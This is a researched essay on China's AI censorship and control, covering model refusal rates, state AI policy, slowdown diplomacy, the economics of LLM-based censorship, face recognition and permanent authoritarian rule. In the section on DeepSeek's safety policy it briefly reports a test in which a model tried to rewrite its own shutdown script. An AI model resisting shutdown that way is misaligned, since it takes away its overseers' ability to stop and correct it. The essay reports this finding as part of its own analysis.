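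In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu made a broader comparison, putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. The answers the Chinese models did give tended to be shorter and less accurate. Part of this may be an indirect effect of older censorship, because a model trained on a censored internet learns from text that leaves out much of the relevant information. Outright refusals are harder to explain that way, because companies usually have to train a model to refuse.

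Counting refusals also misses cases where a model answers with the official line. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested for this in September 2025 and found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. The US competes with China, so the finding warrants some caution, but it agrees with Pan and Xu's. All these tests used models that DeepSeek and Baidu have since replaced.

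Output control is much weaker once a company publishes a model's weights. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original refused. Perplexity reported that the retrained model reasoned about as well as the original.

### Has censorship slowed Chinese AI?

Irene Zhang's forecast seemed right at first. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Baidu launched Ernie Bot in March 2023 with recorded demonstrations, and that its chief executive admitted on stage that the model was "not perfect". Testers soon confirmed that it avoided sensitive subjects. But DeepSeek and other Chinese companies later built models that compete worldwide, despite the same censorship.

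One reason is that most of what people pay AI to do has nothing to do with politics. A programmer who wants a bug fixed does not care how the model answers questions about Tiananmen. Singer and Sheehan suggest another reason, that the authorities may have decided chatbots are less dangerous than social media. A chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one person, while a forbidden post can reach millions. If so, officials have less reason to be strict with chatbots than with Weibo.

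A milder version of the forecast, which appeared in East Asia Forum in August 2026, treats censorship as a "stability tax", a burden placed on developers for the sake of political control. The success of Chinese models abroad does not refute this, since a company can carry such a burden and still compete. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without censorship. American chip controls have restricted Chinese developers since October 2022, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the year to early 2025. Either could account for a remaining gap. The evidence does rule out the original fear, that censorship would keep Chinese companies from competing at all.

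### Few limits on capability

The state's spending is a better guide to how it will control AI development than its speech rules are. Caixin reports a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or nearly 9 billion US dollars. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how the state plans power stations and data centres together, steers public buyers towards Chinese chips and pays universities to train AI researchers. Companies then compete under these conditions, which an official slogan likens to a stage built by the government. In Derek Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Sheehan says that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about".

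Binding limits on AI capability are hard to find by comparison. In July 2024 the Party called for a system to supervise AI safety. Around the start of 2025, sixteen companies made safety commitments similar to those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul, and China set up a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. These steps suggest growing concern, but none forbids a company from training a more powerful model.

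China's leaders have also let companies publish strong open-weight models, which is nearly the opposite of what a government would do if it wanted to control who holds a technology. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would stop these releases, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they have continued. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for more openness and also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

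There are signs that China might tighten its AI rules. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that analysts thought a rule change could be near because models such as GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), were catching up with the best in the world. The same month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Officials had also discussed harsher penalties for stealing AI technology. Earlier, some DeepSeek employees had reportedly handed in their passports because they knew possible state secrets.

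Limits on foreign access would count as development control because they restrict who may hold a model. But their purpose would be to keep valuable technology in China, which a government can do to help its own laboratories win. They would not stop a Chinese company from building a more capable model.

The clearest recent step towards safety came from a company. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December. The policy requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12 percent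 with them. DeepSeek can change its policy at any time, and the comparison with existing models would presumably become easier to pass as other companies released stronger ones.

### Would China agree to slow down?

Many Americans in the AI industry reason that the United States cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't. If the LessWrong comment was right, they are too pessimistic about China. Beijing's first response to a serious proposal for a slowdown did not support the comment. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of new models. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

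It was a poor test, though, because Amodei's essay also asked for tighter chip controls on China and described the Party as a threat. Sheehan and Zhuang argue in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) that the Party will always answer an attack before it considers a proposal. They found scepticism among Chinese technologists and policy experts about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work, but not outright rejection. Some influential experts told them they were interested in slowing down as one response to the risks. Readers cannot check these private conversations, and experts' interest does not mean the government will act. Still, this is better evidence about China's willingness than anything in the history of the Great Firewall.

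That history does support the claim that the Party has the means to regulate AI tightly. A state that can halt Ant Group's share sale could probably stop a handful of companies from training larger models, especially when they depend on it for chips, power and money. But it has lacked a motive, because the dangers of very capable AI are uncertain and mostly in the future, whereas the Party has long seen forbidden speech as a threat. Angela Zhang expects Beijing to act decisively once such a danger is clear, but she worries that by then it may be too late.

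Unemployment might give the Party a motive sooner. In 2024 Angela Zhang wrote that job losses from AI did not yet threaten stability. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the public has since become much more afraid of mass unemployment. As far as outsiders can tell, so have senior officials, who also worry about the public's anxiety. But a government worried about jobs would have more reason to limit how fast employers replace staff than to limit what laboratories build.

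## Could AI make censorship and surveillance cheaper and more complete?

Chinese censorship has always taken a lot of people. Software could block a banned name, but somebody had to read a post to tell whether a joke about river crabs was political. Many writers expect AI to remove the need for so many people, because if software can read and watch as well as a person, the state can monitor everyone for less than it now spends on monitoring some. The Washington Examiner's *Beijing built the world’s greatest AI cage. Now it’s trapped inside* describes a state that can watch more people, more closely, "with less effort than ever before".

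The argument works only where a shortage of labour limits control. Labour is mostly not the limit at the border, where machines already do the filtering. Inside the companies, though, censorship depended on human readers for years, and there is unusually good evidence about what they did.

### What the human censors did

The political scientists King, Pan and Roberts built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could remove them (*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, 2013). They collected posts from the first half of 2011 on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and checked repeatedly whether the posts were still online. About 13 percent disappeared, most within a day.

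They then looked at 87 bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each one. When the event involved a protest or might lead to one, the share of posts removed was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times. Bursts about government policy or ordinary news showed no such rise. During the protest-related bursts, the censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it. They also removed a false rumour that the iodine in salt protected people from radiation, which had sent people in Zhejiang rushing to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident. King and his co-authors concluded that the censors were more worried about people gathering than about criticism of the government.

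That study could not include posts that software had blocked before publication. So King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment, described in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts written by their assistants, randomly assigning posts that supported or opposed the government to the accounts. Writing about a protest-related event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, while supporting the government rather than opposing it made almost no difference.

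Not all scholars accept this account. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts it with a 2014 study by Tai, who argued that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The posts were also written before the Cyberspace Administration became the main regulator, so criticism may be riskier now.

In the experiment, people did almost all of the extra censorship of protest-related posts. Software on 66 of the sites held back at least some posts for checking, and it caught 40 percent of everything the researchers submitted. But it caught posts supporting the government slightly more often than posts attacking it. King and colleagues also set up their own website, and the company that supplied its software advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this ratio, the researchers estimated that Chinese companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. In a talk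 the next year, King (2015) put the total at about 200,000, including censors in government.

### What language models add

In 2011 migrant workers rioted in Zengcheng, which is also known for its lychees. A search for the name finds posts about both the riot and the harvest, so a censor has to read them to tell them apart. People can also avoid a keyword filter by using words that sound like the banned one. "River crab" sounds like "harmonious" in Chinese, and it became a way of mocking the official slogan about a "harmonious society."

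Large language models can deal with both problems by reading the words around the keyword. Batke and Edelson explain in *The Future of the Locknet* that newer models can take in a series of posts, or even a discussion that lasts for days. The message "see you there at seven" looks harmless until the model reads it with an earlier message that names a square. A censor can also describe a new rule to a language model in ordinary sentences, whereas older classifiers usually needed new labelled examples.

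AI can examine pictures too. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, tested Chinese models on 200 images likely to trigger censorship and found that the models censored images as well as text. The study tested what chatbots tell users, but a model that can recognise a forbidden picture could also flag it for a censor.

### Who is using it

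Ryan and colleagues report that AI now carries out much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship systems to smaller companies, so a start-up no longer has to build its own. But the researchers reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found that companies still wanted people for the political and cultural judgement that software lacked. The study relies partly on company filings and procurement documents, which are better evidence of what firms buy and sell than of how well the systems work.

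In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a dataset that a security researcher had found on an unsecured server. It held about 133,000 pieces of text for training a language model to recognise politically sensitive material, including complaints about rural poverty and about police officers who extorted money from businesses. The tool was evidently meant to catch far more than banned words, but TechCrunch could not establish who was building it or whether it was ever used.

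AI companies have found people using their products for surveillance work. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug and promote a social-media monitoring tool. According to the users' sales material, the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not confirm this. In October 2025, OpenAI described another user who had asked for help planning a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk. These reports cover only people who sought help from an American company, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

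China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in July 2026, will test how far AI can extend this monitoring. It makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching, requires the deletion and reporting of content that undermines ethnic unity, and requires local governments to improve their early warning of ethnic tensions. Wei (2026), in *Why China’s ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation*, reports that Beijing says it wants to build a sense of national community, while the European Union and the United States have criticised the law. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could do the work of enforcing a law this broad, but that the law demands more policing than AI can yet do. The models tested for their article still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. The test measured whether models refuse to write such text, not whether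 they can detect it in other people's posts, though a poor grasp of the language would presumably hurt both.

Ryan and colleagues also found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models could not monitor minority languages effectively. Companies have little reason to pay for better models when so few customers speak these languages, so the state is funding models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. In *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, the New York Times reporter Vivian Wang writes that an executive promoting his company's software at a police technology conference in Beijing claimed it could decipher more than 200 Chinese dialects and minority languages.

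### How many reviewers would a censor still need?

The savings depend heavily on how often the software flags harmless posts. Suppose people publish a billion posts a day and one in 10,000 is banned, which makes 100,000 banned posts. A filter that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless posts would produce 99,000 correct flags and about 10 million false alarms. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If a reviewer can check 1,000 posts a day, the censor would need about 10,100 reviewers to check every flag.

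If the filter wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of harmless posts, the total drops to about 199,000 flags, roughly half of them correct, and about 200 reviewers can check them all.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate where a better model would save labour. Reading everything by hand would take a million reviewers, so even the worse filter removes 99 percent of the work. Catching more of the banned posts would barely change the workload, since only 1,000 are left to catch. Nearly all the remaining work is checking false alarms, and a model that could better tell a riot from a lychee harvest would raise fewer of them.

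A second model could also do much of the checking. If each post is 200 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process) and the model costs 10 cents per million tokens, checking all 10.1 million flagged posts would cost about $200 a day.

The censor may also delete everything the filter flags without checking it. The worse filter would then remove about 10 million harmless posts a day, or 1 percent of the total, and the better one about 100,000. Chinese companies might be tempted to do this because they have more to fear from the regulator for missing a banned post than for deleting a harmless one. Their main reason to avoid deleting harmless posts is commercial. In the 2013 experiment, privately owned sites held back far fewer posts for automated review than government sites did, and King and colleagues thought this was because private sites wanted to publish as much as possible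 to attract users. A more accurate filter would let a company satisfy the regulator while annoying fewer customers.

### Face recognition and protest

Surveillance cameras have a similar labour problem, because footage is of little use until someone finds the right face in it. The best-known evidence that AI helps comes from the 2010s, before language models were much use to the police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of unrest across China with local police purchases of face-recognition systems. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

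Police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. It was harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police who expect trouble are also likely to buy more of it, which could make it look useless or even harmful. The researchers therefore looked at weather that makes people more likely to protest, since police cannot control it. Where police had already built up more AI, this weather led to less unrest than it did where they had less. AI bought by other parts of government had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the difference arose simply because the places with more AI were richer or better run.

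This is good evidence that face recognition helped suppress protest, but the unrest figures come from a database built on news reports. If the police also got better at keeping protests out of the news, the measured effect would be too large. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability primarily to AI.

They also found that the purchases helped the industry. Within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company produced about 49 percent more software products, including products for commercial customers. The researchers describe a "perpetuating cycle" in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases improve the AI. In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese face recognition, particularly in years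 when they had unrest.

### Limits on the savings

Batke and Edelson expect language models to cut the cost of censorship substantially, but they doubt that companies can do without people, because users give words new meanings to get past the filters and the government keeps changing what it wants removed. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law goes further and argues that AI cannot censor ideas that are new to it. One of his examples is the blank sheets of paper that people held up to protest against China's Covid controls.

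Law is probably right that a new form of protest will get past the software at first. But the censors that King and colleagues studied seem to have made decisions about events, then removed whatever people posted about them. There were only 87 bursts of posts in six months across all 85 topics. If software can detect that thousands of people are suddenly posting pictures of blank paper, one official can decide what the pictures mean and the software can then remove them. The number of reviewers needed would then grow with the number of new events, which is far smaller than the number of posts. No one has shown that a Chinese company can operate with so few reviewers, and the job advertisements suggest that companies still could not in 2025.

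Another objection is that repression makes the training data worse. People who are afraid write less about politics, or use coded language, so a model gets fewer examples of dissent to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". A government could train its models on posts from X or Facebook, where people speak more freely. But people on those sites write differently from people on Weibo, and Law cites simulations in which the imported data did not make up for the bias.

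The problem seems less serious for censorship than for finding out what people think. A censor does not need to delete a post that somebody was too frightened to write, and companies can train AI on the posts they have already deleted. But a ruler who wants to know whether a city is close to revolt can easily mistake silence for contentment. *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs article by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, makes this argument and warns that AI could reinforce an autocrat's existing beliefs and make his mistakes worse.

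Cheaper surveillance also does not supply more police officers to act on what the software finds. If a system flagged 1 percent of China's 1.4 billion people, the police would have 14 million suspects to investigate. Facial recognition seems to have eased this shortage somewhat, since police forces that bought more of it later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. Much of the system does not need police. Software can delete a message without anyone visiting its author, and colleges issued many of the warnings in the 2026 campaign against individual users.

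It is not known whether AI has lowered the total cost of control. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. That figure covers public security in general, so even a large saving on reading posts might barely change it. There is better evidence that AI has made censorship easier for small companies to buy.

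### Could AI make authoritarian rule permanent?

Some people fear that AI could keep a dictatorship in power indefinitely. The economist Bryan Caplan described an early version of this worry in *The Totalitarian Threat* in 2008. He argued that totalitarian regimes in the Soviet Union and China had softened largely because new leaders believed in the system less than the old ones had. Technology that could screen people for loyalty might keep such leaders from taking power. AI might also let a ruler govern with fewer people, leaving fewer who could turn against him.

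Beraja and colleagues' "perpetuating cycle" is the closest thing to evidence for this, but they studied one technology in one country over less than a decade. Batke and Edelson predict much less dramatic change in the coming years, with enforcement continuing to tighten while censorship looks largely the same to most users.

Permanent rule would require much more than cheap censorship and surveillance. Dictators have often fallen when soldiers or police refused to fire on a crowd, or when other members of the elite changed sides. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were machines he could control would not face those refusals. That is a forecast about AI systems far more autonomous than the filters and cameras in these studies, which still leave people to decide whether to use force.
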